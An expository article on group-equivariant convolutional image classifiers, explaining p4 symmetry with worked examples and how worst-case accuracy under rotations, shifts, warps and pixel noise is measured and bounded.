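# Group-equivariant image classifiers under worst-case rotations, shifts, warps and pixel noise

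## What does built-in rotation symmetry promise?

A group-equivariant convolutional network is an image classifier whose designer ties its weights together so that rotating the input by certain angles changes the internal features predictably. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) introduced the design as an extension of the ordinary convolutional neural network (CNN), whose features already change predictably when the image shifts. The main attraction of these networks is that they learn more from the same number of training images, particularly when the images have no natural "up", as in tissue microscopy or satellite photographs. They could also defend against someone who rotates a picture to fool a classifier, but that depends on what the symmetry guarantees, which is narrower than the name suggests.

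### Convolution and shifts

A convolution layer holds a small grid of learned weights, called a filter. The layer places the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats this. The sums form a new grid, the feature map, with large values wherever the image resembles the filter.

Since the same weights serve at every position, moving the image three pixels to the right moves the feature map three pixels to the right and, apart from effects at the border, changes nothing else. Write f for the image, ψ for the filter, ⋆ for the slide-and-sum operation and L_t for a shift by t. Then

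(L_t f) ⋆ ψ = L_t (f ⋆ ψ).

The proof takes one substitution. At position x, the left side equals Σ_y f(y − t) ψ(y − x). Replacing y with y + t gives Σ_y f(y) ψ(y − (x − t)), which is the original feature map at x − t.

Ordinary convolution is generally not equivariant to rotation. Cohen and Welling show that rotating an image and then applying a filter gives the same result as applying the filter, rotated the opposite way, to the original image and then rotating the resulting map. An ordinary CNN may not contain that counter-rotated filter. Zhou, Ye and colleagues observed in *Oriented Response Networks* (2017) that trained networks often contain rotated near-copies of one filter, but nothing forces the set to be complete. The remedy is to build all the rotated copies into the network.

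### Groups, orbits, equivariance

We can define "all the copies" using group theory. A group is a set of transformations that contains the result of doing any two of them in a row, and the reverse of each. The four rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group. Combining them with all whole-pixel shifts gives the group p4, and adding mirror reflections gives p4m. Neither group contains a rotation by 20°. A designer could not add that rotation alone, because the group would also have to contain 40°, 60° and so on around the circle, for at least eighteen rotations in total.

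The orbit of an image is the set of all versions of it that the group produces. A photograph of a cat has an orbit of four pictures under the four quarter-turns.

A network f is equivariant to the group if, for every image x and every transformation g in the group,

f(gx) = ρ(g) f(x),

where ρ(g) is a fixed, known operation on the features. It need not look like a rotation. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) does nothing, so that f(gx) = f(x). A classifier should end up invariant, but its inner layers should not be invariant too early. Worrall, Garbin and colleagues (2016), in *Harmonic Networks*, give the example of a butterfly detector. If the features for the wings carry no orientation, the detector cannot notice a butterfly whose wings sit at an impossible angle to each other.

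### A p4 layer, with numbers

Suppose a 3×3 image has the rows 3 1 0, 0 2 0 and 0 0 0, and a 2×2 filter has the rows 1 1 and −1 −1. The filter subtracts the lower two pixels of a patch from the upper two, so it responds to bright pixels above dark ones. Its output on the top-left patch is 3 + 1 − 0 − 2 = 2. The filter fits in four positions, so its outputs form a 2×2 feature map.

A p4 layer turns this filter anticlockwise by 90° three times. The four filters respond to brightness above, on the left, below and on the right, and the layer stacks their maps. The table gives the maps for the upright image and for the same image turned 90° anticlockwise, which has rows 0 0 0, 1 2 0 and 3 0 0. A slash separates the two rows of each map.

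| Filter responds to brightness | Upright image | Turned image |
|---|---|---|
| above | 2 −1 / 2 2 | −3 −2 / 0 2 |
| on the left | 0 3 / −2 2 | −1 2 / 2 2 |
| below | −2 1 / −2 −2 | 3 2 / 0 −2 |
| on the right | 0 −3 / 2 −2 | 1 −2 / −2 −2 |
| largest of the four | 2 3 / 2 2 | 3 2 / 2 2 |

Turning the image by 90° turns each map by 90° and moves it down one place in the stack, with the bottom map moving to the top. For example, the "above" map 2 −1 / 2 2 turns into −1 2 / 2 2 and becomes the "left" map. This combined rotation and reordering is ρ(g) for a quarter-turn.

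Orientation pooling keeps the largest of the four values at each position, as in the last row of the table. This reduces the stack to a single map that turns with the image but no longer permutes. Averaging that map over its positions also removes the turning, giving 2.25 for both images. A layer with only the original filter would have averaged 1.25 on the upright image and −0.75 on the turned one.

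From the second layer on, the input is a stack of four maps, so each filter needs four slices. The layer rotates such a filter by rotating each slice and cyclically shifting the slices by one place. The general formula is [f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h), where h ranges over the whole group, not just pixel positions, and the shift proof above applies with almost no changes. Functions that act on each number separately, such as setting negative values to zero, preserve the rule, and so does a bias term if all four orientations share it. Designers can therefore stack any number of these layers.

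Cohen and Welling tested the design on rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits at random angles. An ordinary seven-layer CNN misclassified 5.03% of the test digits, while its p4 counterpart, with about the same number of weights, misclassified 2.28%. A version that pooled over orientations after every layer misclassified 3.21%, which supports the butterfly argument. These error rates are averages over random angles, so they don't measure performance at the worst angle for each digit.

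### Other ways to build it in

A p4m network works the same way but adds reflections, so its feature maps come in groups of eight instead of four, as *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) describes for tissue images. The gain also extends to pictures with a natural "up". Cohen and Welling cut the error of a 44-layer network from 9.45% to 6.46% by switching to p4m convolutions on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, mostly of upright objects.

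Copying filters takes more computation as the number of angles grows. The Harmonic Networks of Worrall and colleagues avoid the copies by restricting every filter to the form R(r) e^{i(mφ + β)}, where r is the distance from the filter's centre and φ is the angle around it. The network learns the profile R and the offset β. The whole number m, called the rotation order, sets how often the pattern repeats around the circle. Turning the patch under such a filter by any angle θ multiplies the response by e^{imθ}, which leaves its size unchanged and advances its phase by mθ. A turn of 20° therefore moves the phase by 20° when m = 1 and by 40° when m = 2. When m = 0, the response does not change. Orders add up from layer to layer, so if they sum to zero along every path through the network, the output is in theory invariant to rotation by any angle. *Beyond classification* (2026), a study of galaxy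 mergers, still calls Harmonic Networks a good benchmark for equivariant designs.

Filters of this sort, which a linear formula can rotate to any angle, are called steerable. Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, brought most of the known designs under a single condition on the filter k,

k(gx) = ρ_out(g) k(x) ρ_in(g⁻¹),

where ρ_in and ρ_out describe how a layer's input and output features transform. Their software solves this condition once for the chosen group and leaves the network to learn how to mix the solutions. The group may contain N evenly spaced rotations or the whole circle. On digits that were both rotated and mirrored, the test error fell as N grew and levelled off at around 8 to 12 orientations. A footnote in the paper matters a good deal for robustness. On a square grid of pixels only quarter-turns and flips are exact symmetries, and equivariance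 to any other angle is approximate, whatever the formulas say about a continuous plane. Worrall and colleagues blur the input of each layer slightly to keep the sampling error down.

The Oriented Response Networks of Zhou and colleagues go back to using rotated copies of each filter, usually four or eight. Turning a 3×3 filter by 45° moves its eight outer weights one place round the ring, which takes little computation but only approximates a rotation. At the top of the network, the designer can either pool over orientations or find the orientation with the strongest response and shift the list of responses to start there. Shifting keeps more of the information.

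*Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) leaves the filters unchanged and instead adds a module intended to undo the transformation. A small network takes the image and predicts the parameters of a rotation, scaling or more general warp. The module then uses them to resample the image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Training needs only class labels. On rotated digits, this reduced a CNN's error from 1.2% to 0.7%. But the small network is an ordinary CNN that has to learn what rotated inputs look like, and nothing in the design ensures that its predictions change correctly when the image is rotated.

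### The exact promise

Suppose a classifier really is invariant, so that f(gx) = f(x) for every image x and every g in the group. It then gives a single label to each orbit. If that label is right for the upright image, it is right for all the other versions, and if it is wrong, it is wrong for all of them. For any set of test images it follows that

worst-case accuracy over the group = average accuracy over the group = accuracy on the unrotated images.

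An attacker who may apply any rotation in the group cannot change the classifier's label. This holds for any values of the weights and requires no rotated training images. The built-in symmetry does not make the classifier more accurate on upright images, and it is a drawback where orientation carries meaning, because a 6 and the same 6 upside down must get the same label, even if the second would pass for a 9.

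Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, trained 44-layer networks on upright CIFAR-10 images and tested them in all four quarter-turn positions. An exactly equivariant p4 network scored 93.41% both on the upright images and on average over the four positions. The ordinary network scored 93.20% on the upright images but averaged 52.68% over the four positions. That average includes the upright position, so the network averaged about 39% over the other three, and its worst-case accuracy cannot be higher than that.

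Quarter-turn symmetry can fail when a network shrinks its feature maps. Most networks do this by moving the filter or pooling window more than one pixel at a time, a step length called the stride. A 2×2 window with stride 2 on a map five pixels wide never reaches the last column. After a quarter-turn it misses a different strip of the picture, which breaks the symmetry. Edixhoven and colleagues prove that quarter-turn equivariance survives only if, in every layer, the input width minus the window width is a multiple of the stride. They trained a tiny p4 network to tell an image from its own quarter-turn, which an exactly symmetric network could not do. It succeeded with a 32-pixel image and failed with a 33-pixel one. Their CIFAR-10 network with the unsuitable input size scored 94.80% on upright images, better than the exact version, but only 79.19% over the four turns. *Attentive Group Equivariant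 Convolutional Networks* (2020) had already reported the same flaw in its CIFAR-10 models. *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (2021), by Xu, Kim and colleagues, starts from the fact that pooling and strided convolution, unlike plain convolution, are not equivariant to shifts. In practice, a p4 network can therefore be equivariant to quarter-turns but not to a shift of one pixel.

The last layer can also stop the classifier from being rotation-invariant, even when every layer below it is equivariant. In the worked example, averaging each of the four maps over its positions gives the list 1.25, 0.75, −1.25, −0.75 for the upright image and −0.75, 1.25, 0.75, −1.25 for the turned image. These are the same numbers moved along by one place. An ordinary final layer has a separate weight for each place in the list, so it will in general produce different scores for the two images.

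Zhou and colleagues trained networks on upright digits and tested them on digits at random angles. The ordinary CNN misclassified 56.28%. An Oriented Response Network with eight orientations and an ordinary final stage did no better, at 58.98%. With orientation pooling at the top, the error dropped to 16.67%, and with alignment, to 16.21%. Spatial transformers, which had no rotated digits to learn from, stayed at about 56%. The symmetry guarantee covers only the rotations in the group, and most random angles fall between those, so the remaining error of about 16% does not contradict it.

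### Three kinds of attack

The promise concerns the worst case, as does the study of adversarial examples. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that networks that do well on new images nevertheless fail on altered ones that look no different from the originals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the alterations as small but deliberately worst-case. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, define an image x′ as an adversarial example for x if the two look alike to a person but the classifier gives them different labels. Nobody has a formula for "look alike", so each kind of attack has its own set of permitted changes.

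A rigid motion rotates the whole image by an angle θ and shifts it by δu and δv pixels. With the centre of the image as origin, the pixel at (u, v) moves to (u cos θ − v sin θ + δu, u sin θ + v cos θ + δv). The attacker chooses only these three numbers, θ, δu and δv, within set limits.

A smooth warp gives every pixel its own displacement. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) search for the field of displacements that minimises L_adv + τ L_flow. L_adv is small when the classifier gives the wrong label that the attacker wants. L_flow adds up how differently neighbouring pixels move, so it is zero when the whole picture shifts and large when the warp tears the picture apart.

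An L-infinity perturbation changes an image's brightness or colour but not its geometry, and no pixel value changes by more than a budget ε. The fastest version takes one step, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), which changes each pixel in the direction that increases the network's loss L. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) studies a stronger version that takes many small steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one.

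Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, tried all three kinds of attack on group-equivariant, Harmonic and Oriented Response Networks, though not every attack on every network. The symmetry guarantee covers very little of what such attackers may do. If they can rotate an image by up to 30° either way, the only p4 rotation in that range is 0°. Smooth warps other than plain shifts are outside the group. For pixel changes, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues point out in *Can we have it all?* that if a perturbation fools an exactly invariant classifier on an image, the same perturbation, rotated with the image, fools it on the rotated image too. The highest fooling rate an attacker can reach is therefore the same on the rotated images as on the originals, which doesn't help a defender.

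## How is accuracy under the worst rotation and shift measured?

A rotation and a shift together have only three parameters, so a tester can try a dense sample of all the possible attacks, which would be infeasible for pixel noise. Engstrom and colleagues based their test on this approach in a paper they posted in 2017 and published in 2019.

### The grid attack

The attacker may rotate an image by up to 30° in either direction and shift it by up to roughly 10% of its width along each axis. The largest shift is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and 24 pixels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, whose images are 299 pixels wide here. The network is tested on a grid of 31 angles, 2° apart, and five shifts along each axis, which gives 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 versions of each image, including the original. Grid accuracy is the share of images for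 which the network labels all 775 versions correctly.

A rotated pixel rarely lands exactly on a pixel of the original, so the software takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones (bilinear interpolation). It fills the empty corners with black. On CIFAR-10 the five shifts are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels. An exact p4 network's guarantee covers only nine of the 775 versions, the unrotated ones with whole-pixel shifts.

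Engstrom and colleagues compared the grid with three attacks that take less computation. The simplest applies one random rotation and shift from the same range. Worst-of-k draws k random combinations and keeps the one on which the network does worst. Like the grid, it needs only the network's outputs. The gradient attack also needs the weights. It starts from random values of the three parameters and takes 200 small steps in the direction that raises the network's loss.

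The table shows the percentage accuracy of ordinary residual networks (ResNets, a common deep CNN design) after standard training. The last two columns are from a control experiment with padded images.

| Versions tested | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CIFAR-10, padded | ImageNet, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untouched image | 92.62 | 75.96 | 91.81 | 73.60 |
| one random version | 60.93 | 63.39 | 70.23 | 46.59 |
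| gradient attack | 62.69 | 63.12 | – | – |
| worst of 10 | 20.13 | 47.83 | 25.51 | 29.51 |
| grid, shifts only | 66.17 | 60.42 | 83.38 | 28.03 |
| grid, rotations only | 24.71 | 44.98 | 12.44 | 23.81 |
| full grid | 2.80 | 31.42 | 6.55 | 15.38 |

On CIFAR-10, searching the full grid of rotations and shifts reduces accuracy from 93% to almost zero. Ten random tries cause most of that drop, while 200 gradient steps reduce accuracy no more than a single random try does.

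Combining rotations with shifts lowers accuracy more than either does alone, most clearly on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The ordinary network's accuracy there was 89.80% under the grid of shifts and 70.98% under the grid of rotations, but 26.02% under the full grid. The network misclassified at most about 39% of the digits under either separate grid, so it misclassified at least a third of all digits only when they were rotated and shifted at once.

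A rotation also pushes the corners of an image out of the frame, which could lower accuracy by removing content the network needs. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues placed the images on a larger black canvas, so that no transformation cut anything off, and trained new networks on these padded images. Grid accuracy rose slightly on CIFAR-10, to 6.55%, and fell by half on ImageNet, to 15.38%, so lost content cannot explain the collapse in accuracy. The way the gaps are filled does have some effect, however. Networks trained with black fill and tested with gaps filled by mirroring the image at its border, or the reverse, lost a significant amount of accuracy.

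### Why gradients miss the worst case

Gradient attacks are the standard tool against pixel noise and work very well. Mathematically, they can also be used on a rotation angle. Interpolation gives the rate at which each pixel's value changes with the angle, and the network gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel's value. The chain rule combines these to give the rate at which the loss changes with the angle.

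A search that follows the slope of the loss can miss the worst rotation and shift because it stops at a nearby peak, where the network may still label the image correctly. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for sample images against the angle and horizontal shift, and found many separate peaks, a lot of them low. If a photograph fools the network only between −24° and −20°, for example, a search that starts at 5° might climb to a small peak at 8° and stop there. For MNIST digits, the loss has fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the slope is too close to zero to guide the search. Testing only the two extreme angles would not work either, because the angles that fool an ImageNet network often form several separate intervals for one image.

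Some of this ruggedness probably comes from the pixel grid. As a CIFAR-10 image rotates by 30°, a point 16 pixels from the centre moves about 8 pixels and takes its value from one group of original pixels after another. Its value can have a kink each time the group changes, as Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*.

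Pixel noise gives the attacker 3,072 numbers to adjust on a CIFAR-10 image, and earlier studies found that searches from different starting points ended at similarly high losses. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that having so few parameters is what makes the low peaks such an obstacle, presumably because three parameters offer few ways around one. (They also combined the two kinds of attack, and the losses in accuracy roughly added up.)

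Their comparison is a little unfair to gradient search, which would do at least as well as worst-of-10 if it started from the same ten random points and kept the worst version it found. But it would also take far more computation, and later evidence does not suggest that the extra steps help much. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, attacked a system that estimates an aircraft's position from pictures of the runway. A modern gradient attack with an adaptive step size did no better than random search when they varied only the camera's roll angle, and did worse when they also varied image contrast.

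A network can look robust to rotation simply because the attack was weak. The CIFAR-10 network in the table would seem to have a worst-case accuracy of 63% rather than 3% if it were tested only with the gradient attack.

### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Testing a classifier on one randomly rotated and shifted version of each image estimates its average accuracy, which is the fraction of correct predictions over all images and all versions. Worst-case accuracy is the fraction of images that the classifier gets right in every version.

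If a network classifies ten versions of each of ten images and gets 90 of the 100 predictions right, its average accuracy is 90%. Its worst-case accuracy is also 90% if all ten errors fall on one image, because the network gets the other nine right in every version, but it is 0% if each image has one error.

In general, let a_i be the share of versions of image i that the network labels correctly, and let there be N images. Then

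average accuracy A = (1/N) Σ a_i,

worst-case accuracy W = the share of images with a_i = 1.

An image with a_i = 1 adds 1/N to both W and A. Any other image adds nothing to W and zero or more to A. So W cannot exceed A, and the two are equal only when every a_i is 0 or 1. An exactly invariant classifier meets this condition when the transformations come from its own group.

Average accuracy A also gives a lower bound on grid accuracy W, but a very weak one. If each image has m versions, the network misclassifies at least 1/m of the versions of any image that fails, so W ≥ 1 − m(1 − A). On the 775-point grid, a network with an average accuracy of 99.87% can therefore have a grid accuracy of zero.

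Worst-of-k accuracy lies between the two measures. It counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all k random draws. Image i passes with probability a_i^k, so the expected accuracy is (1/N) Σ a_i^k. With k = 1 this is the average accuracy. As k grows, the contribution of every image with a_i < 1 shrinks to zero, and the result approaches W. In the example where each image fails in one version out of ten, worst-of-10 accuracy would be about 35%, compared with an average of 90% and a true worst-case accuracy of 0%.

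In the same notation, (1 − A)/(1 − W) is the average share of versions that a network misclassifies, among images with at least one misclassified version. For an ordinary network, using random-version accuracy for A and grid accuracy for W gives rough estimates of 8% on MNIST, 40% on CIFAR-10 and 53% on ImageNet. The network misclassifies these MNIST digits in few of their versions, which is why random testing overstates its robustness there, with 94.23% accuracy on random versions against 26.02% on the grid.

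A change to the network can therefore raise average accuracy a lot without improving worst-case accuracy. If every image goes from 50% of its versions correct to 90%, average accuracy rises by 40 points and worst-case accuracy stays at zero. Engstrom and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained an ImageNet network on randomly rotated and shifted images. Accuracy on random versions rose from 63.39% to 68.60%, but grid accuracy rose only from 31.42% to 32.90%. Most papers on equivariant networks report averages, so a claim that built-in symmetry makes a network robust may not hold for the worst case.

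The right measure depends on the threat. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that training for the worst case can be overly conservative, and propose robustness to most perturbations instead of all. In the notation above, an image would count as correct if a_i is at least, say, 0.99. That seems sensible when rotations arise by chance, but an attacker who can choose the angle needs only one that the classifier gets wrong.

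### Between the grid points

An attacker can use any rotation and shift in the continuous range, not just the 775 combinations on the grid. An image classified correctly at all 775 may still be misclassified somewhere between them, so grid accuracy is an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy. Adding points to the grid can lower this bound but never raise it.

The looseness of the bound depends on the spacing between points, and the same 775 points are much sparser on large images. Neighbouring shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on CIFAR-10 and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that even a one-pixel shift significantly changed the internal representation of about 40% of test images in leading image models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2.

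One of the networks tested on ImageNet in *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) shows how a grid can hide failures. The network is exactly invariant to whole-pixel shifts, provided that pixels leaving the image on one side re-enter on the other. Its worst-case accuracy was 68.4% on a grid of whole-pixel shifts, the same as on untouched images, but 62.9% on a grid with half-pixel steps. Because whole-pixel shifts make no difference to this network, the 169 points of the half-pixel grid amount to only four distinct cases: no shift, half a pixel sideways, half a pixel vertically, and both. The three half-pixel cases together caused errors on an additional 5.5% of all images.

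One remedy is a finer grid, but halving the spacing in three dimensions takes about eight times as many points. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) instead present GeoRobust, a program that uses the results so far to choose where to search next. The margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The label is right as long as the margin is positive, so GeoRobust searches the whole continuous range for the lowest margin.

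It treats the range as a box with the untransformed image at its centre. It measures the margin at the centre and at two more points along each axis, a third of the box's width to either side. Then it cuts the box into smaller ones, each centred on a measured point. With three parameters, the first round gives seven boxes, and the largest are around the points with the lowest margins.

GeoRobust then chooses which boxes to cut next. Suppose the margin can change by at most K per unit of distance. A box with margin ℓ at its centre and half-width σ then cannot contain a margin below ℓ − Kσ. K is unknown, so GeoRobust picks the boxes that have the lowest bound for at least one value of K. These include boxes where the margin is already low and large boxes that the search has barely explored. GeoRobust also adds some of the next-best boxes, because a graphics processor can evaluate many images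 at once in little extra time.

Every round cuts at least one of the largest remaining boxes, so the search eventually reaches every part of the range. Wang and colleagues prove that after T rounds with n parameters, the lowest margin found is within K(T + 1)^(−1/n) of the true minimum. With three parameters, halving this bound takes about eight times as many rounds, just as halving the spacing of a grid takes eight times as many points.

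Wang and colleagues tested an ImageNet network with 74% accuracy, allowing rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling by up to 10%. For rotation alone, GeoRobust, a grid and random search all gave a worst-case accuracy of 58%. For rotation and shift together, GeoRobust gave 46%, the grid 49% and random search 51%. GeoRobust took 4.1 seconds per image and the grid took 29.3. With scaling added, GeoRobust and a grid of 100,000 points both gave 46%, but GeoRobust needed only about 1,300 queries per image. Theau and Ducoffe likewise found worse cases with GeoRobust than with gradients or random search, at every range of roll angles they tried.

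A decent grid thus seems adequate for one parameter, but with three it seems to overestimate accuracy by a few points. This hardly affects Engstrom and colleagues' main result, since their grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 is already only 2.80%. Their ImageNet figure of 31.42% is probably somewhat too high. The errors matter more when comparing defences, because a gap of two or three points on a coarse grid may be weak evidence of which network is more robust.

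GeoRobust's guarantee holds if the network's scores change at a rate bounded by some constant K and the search runs long enough, but the ImageNet runs stopped after at most 150 rounds. For three parameters, the proven gap is then still 0.19K, and computing the smallest valid K for a deep network is intractable in general. GeoRobust also reports a "verified" accuracy, which relies on an estimate of how low the margin could go. The estimate uses the steepest slope the search has found so far, so it would be wrong if the margin dropped more steeply between two measured points.

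Verified accuracy can be far below accuracy under attack. Wang and colleagues ran GeoRobust on 18 ImageNet classifiers, none of them with built-in rotation symmetry, and allowed rotation, shift and scaling together. Accuracy under attack ranged from 10.6% for a 34-layer ResNet to 65.6% for BEiT, a large vision transformer. Swin, another transformer, had 34.6% accuracy under attack and 13.2% verified accuracy.

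Proofs that cover every angle in a range exist for small networks. Batten and colleagues compute upper and lower limits for each pixel over the range, then use a solver to check whether any image within those limits could change the label. This gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, whereas testing a grid of angles gives an upper bound. For an MNIST network with 99.1% accuracy, they proved that 92.9% of the digits keep their correct label under every rotation of up to 30°, after splitting the range into ten pieces. Larger pieces are harder to verify. On another small convolutional network, with rotations of up to 10° in one piece and a limit of 30 minutes per image, the solver proved 48% of the test digits safe and left the rest undecided, with no counterexamples found.

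## Why does the promise fail between the symmetric angles?

Exact invariance to a few rotations can reduce the range of angles an attacker has to search. The size of the reduction depends only on how many rotations the group contains, and it is zero for the usual attack on a p4 network.

### What n rotations cover

Suppose a classifier f is exactly invariant to rotation by 360°/n, and therefore to every multiple of that angle. Write R_θ for rotation by θ. Every angle is at most half a step from the nearest multiple, so θ = k · 360°/n + r, where k is a whole number and r lies between −180°/n and 180°/n. Then

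f(R_θ x) = f(R_{k·360°/n} R_r x) = f(R_r x).

The label at θ is the label at r, so any failure on the circle has a copy within half a step of the upright image. It follows that

worst-case accuracy over the full circle = worst-case accuracy over ±180°/n.

That range is ±45° for n = 4, ±22.5° for n = 8 and ±11.25° for n = 16. A p4 network that misclassifies an image at 20° also misclassifies it at 110°, 200° and 290°. Whether it classifies the image correctly at 20° depends on its training.

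The usual attack rotates the image by up to 30° either way. These angles all lie within ±45°, so no two differ by 90°, and the p4 guarantee doesn't narrow the range of distinct rotations available to the attacker. An exact network with n = 8 would help a little, because rotations from 22.5° to 30° would be equivalent to those from −22.5° to −15°. With n = 16, the range would shrink to ±11.25°.

The symmetry does reduce the range of angles that training has to cover. Edixhoven and colleagues trained networks on digits whose rotations clustered around 45°, with a standard deviation of 20° or 40°, and tested them at all angles. The exact p4 network became almost invariant to rotation by any angle, while the other networks' accuracy dropped sharply at angles missing from the training data. The derivation predicts this, because angles from 0° to 90° make up one full step for n = 4, and the symmetry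 copies whatever the network learns there to the rest of the circle.

A designer could try to leave the attacker no useful rotation by making n very large, but computation grows in proportion to n. In a CIFAR-10 image, a rotation of 1.8° moves the middle of an edge, 16 pixels from the centre, by half a pixel. Keeping r below 1.8° takes about 100 orientations. *REViT* (Zaheer, Holston and Park, 2026) built rotation symmetry into a vision transformer, a design that lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly. A small version needed 29 million multiplications and additions without rotations, 116 million with four rotations and 233 million with eight.

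Average accuracy stops improving long before n reaches 100. On rotated digits, Weiler and Cesa measured a test error of 1.02% for n = 4, 0.84% for n = 8, 0.80% for n = 12 and 0.82% for n = 16. The best of their networks for the whole circle had an error of 1.01%. The accuracy of the transformers also peaked at n = 12, at 99.01%, and fell to 98.89% at n = 16. All these networks were trained on digits at every angle, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the symmetry. But they give little reason to expect that more orientations alone will close the gaps.

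### Turning a square grid

The derivation treats a rotation by r followed by a rotation by a multiple of 360°/n as a single rotation by θ. On a pixel grid this works for quarter-turns, which only move values between pixels, but a 45° turn needs interpolation.

Suppose a 3×3 patch has a vertical white line, of brightness 100, on a black background. To fill the middle pixel of the top edge after a 45° anticlockwise turn, the software calculates where that point came from, which is 0.71 pixels above the centre and 0.71 to the right. Bilinear interpolation gives the top-right corner pixel a weight of 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.50, the two edge pixels next to it 0.21 each, and the centre 0.09. Each new corner pixel comes from a point 1.41 pixels from the centre, which is 0.41 pixels beyond the nearest edge pixel. If everything outside the patch is black, the new corner gets 0.59 times that edge pixel's value.

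| Patch | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0, 100, 0 | 0, 100, 0 | 0, 100, 0 |
| turned by 45° | 59, 29, 0 | 29, 100, 29 | 0, 29, 59 |
| turned by 45° again | 17, 21, 17 | 50, 100, 50 | 17, 21, 17 |
| turned once by 90° | 0, 0, 0 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |

Two turns of 45° should equal one turn of 90°, but the ends of the line have lost half their brightness, and the pixels that should be black are grey. The patch exaggerates the effect because all but one of its pixels are on the border, but thin lines and fine texture blur in the same way inside a large image. So when someone turns an image by 45°, even a network with n = 8 doesn't receive an exact rotated copy.

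The filters sit on a grid too, and a ring of radius R passes through only about 2πR pixels. If a steerable filter's pattern has fewer than two pixels per repeat around the ring, it looks like a slower pattern, which behaves differently under rotation. Weiler and Cesa therefore discard fast patterns on the inner rings. This keeps the filters approximately equivariant but limits how much orientation detail they can detect near their centres.

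Several recent papers bound the resulting error. *Noise Stability and Rotational Equivariance of Image-Induced Hamiltonian Spectra* (2026), which is about dividing images into regions, reports that the error vanishes at the four quarter-turn positions and peaks near 45°, and gives a bound proportional to the pixel spacing. *Rotation Equivariant Arbitrary-scale Image Super-Resolution* (2025) derives a bound for rotation-equivariant networks that sharpen images. This bound holds at any angle and depends mainly on the pixel spacing and the number of orientations. *A Regularization-Guided Equivariant Approach for Image Restoration* (2025) notes that the error would reach zero only with infinitely small pixels and infinitely many orientations.

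Sampling more directions reduces only part of the error. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025) bounds the error with one term for the finite number of sampled directions and another for interpolating the rotated feature map. The first term falls in inverse proportion to the number of directions under linear interpolation, but does not fall under nearest-neighbour interpolation. The second depends on how the rotation lines up with the pixel grid, so adding directions does not reduce it.

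Orbit mapping, which turns every image to a standard orientation before classifying it, has the same problem. *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) proves that the method is invariant for continuous images. On pixel images, interpolation can change the orientation the method picks, so the paper does not claim exact invariance there.

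Rotating a square image also pushes its corners out of the frame, removing about 15% of its area at 30° and 17% at 45°. The empty triangles left in the frame are filled with new content, which reveals that the image was rotated. To remove this effect from their measurements, Edixhoven and colleagues blacked out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, in both training and testing. This mask makes the test of rotation cleaner, but it discards 21% of the image. An attacker also has no reason to apply it, so the defender's system would have to do so automatically.

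### Strides and aliasing

At unsuitable image sizes, strides break even the quarter-turn symmetry, and networks learn to use the resulting asymmetry. Edixhoven and colleagues trained an 18-layer p4 network on ImageNet at the usual 224 pixels. During training, they compared the features of turned images with the turned features of the originals. In the network's last stage, the difference grew and ended up larger than with random weights. The same network scored 72.48% on upright images but averaged 60.01% over the four quarter-turns. With a suitable input size, it scored 72.55% on both. The difference also grew late in training on microscope images of tissue, where orientation should carry no information.

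Strides do more damage when the image shifts. A detector might respond only when an eye is exactly at the centre of its window. With a stride of 2, the layer keeps the responses at even positions and drops the rest, so moving the image by one pixel can make the eye disappear from the feature map. Strides multiply from layer to layer. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) calculate a combined stride of 60 for the InceptionResNetV2 network, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 shifts.

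One study moved 1,000 ImageNet photographs by a single pixel and counted how often the predicted class changed. When the photographs were shrunk to about 100 pixels and placed on a black background, some networks changed their prediction in nearly 30% of cases. When the photographs almost filled the frame, the figure was about 10%. The shifts weren't chosen to cause errors, so an attacker who searched for the worst shift would presumably change more predictions.

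These failures matter for rotation because a rotation shifts different parts of the image by different amounts. At 20°, a point 5 pixels from the centre moves 1.7 pixels and a point 10 pixels out moves 3.5. No stride can line up with all these shifts.

The problem is an example of aliasing, in which a pattern that varies too fast for the sampling grid looks like a slower one. A row of 32 pixels can represent up to 16 cycles, so a pattern of 20 cycles looks like one of 12 cycles running the other way. When the features should move by one pixel, this aliased part effectively moves by 0.6 pixels in the wrong direction, according to a formula in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022).

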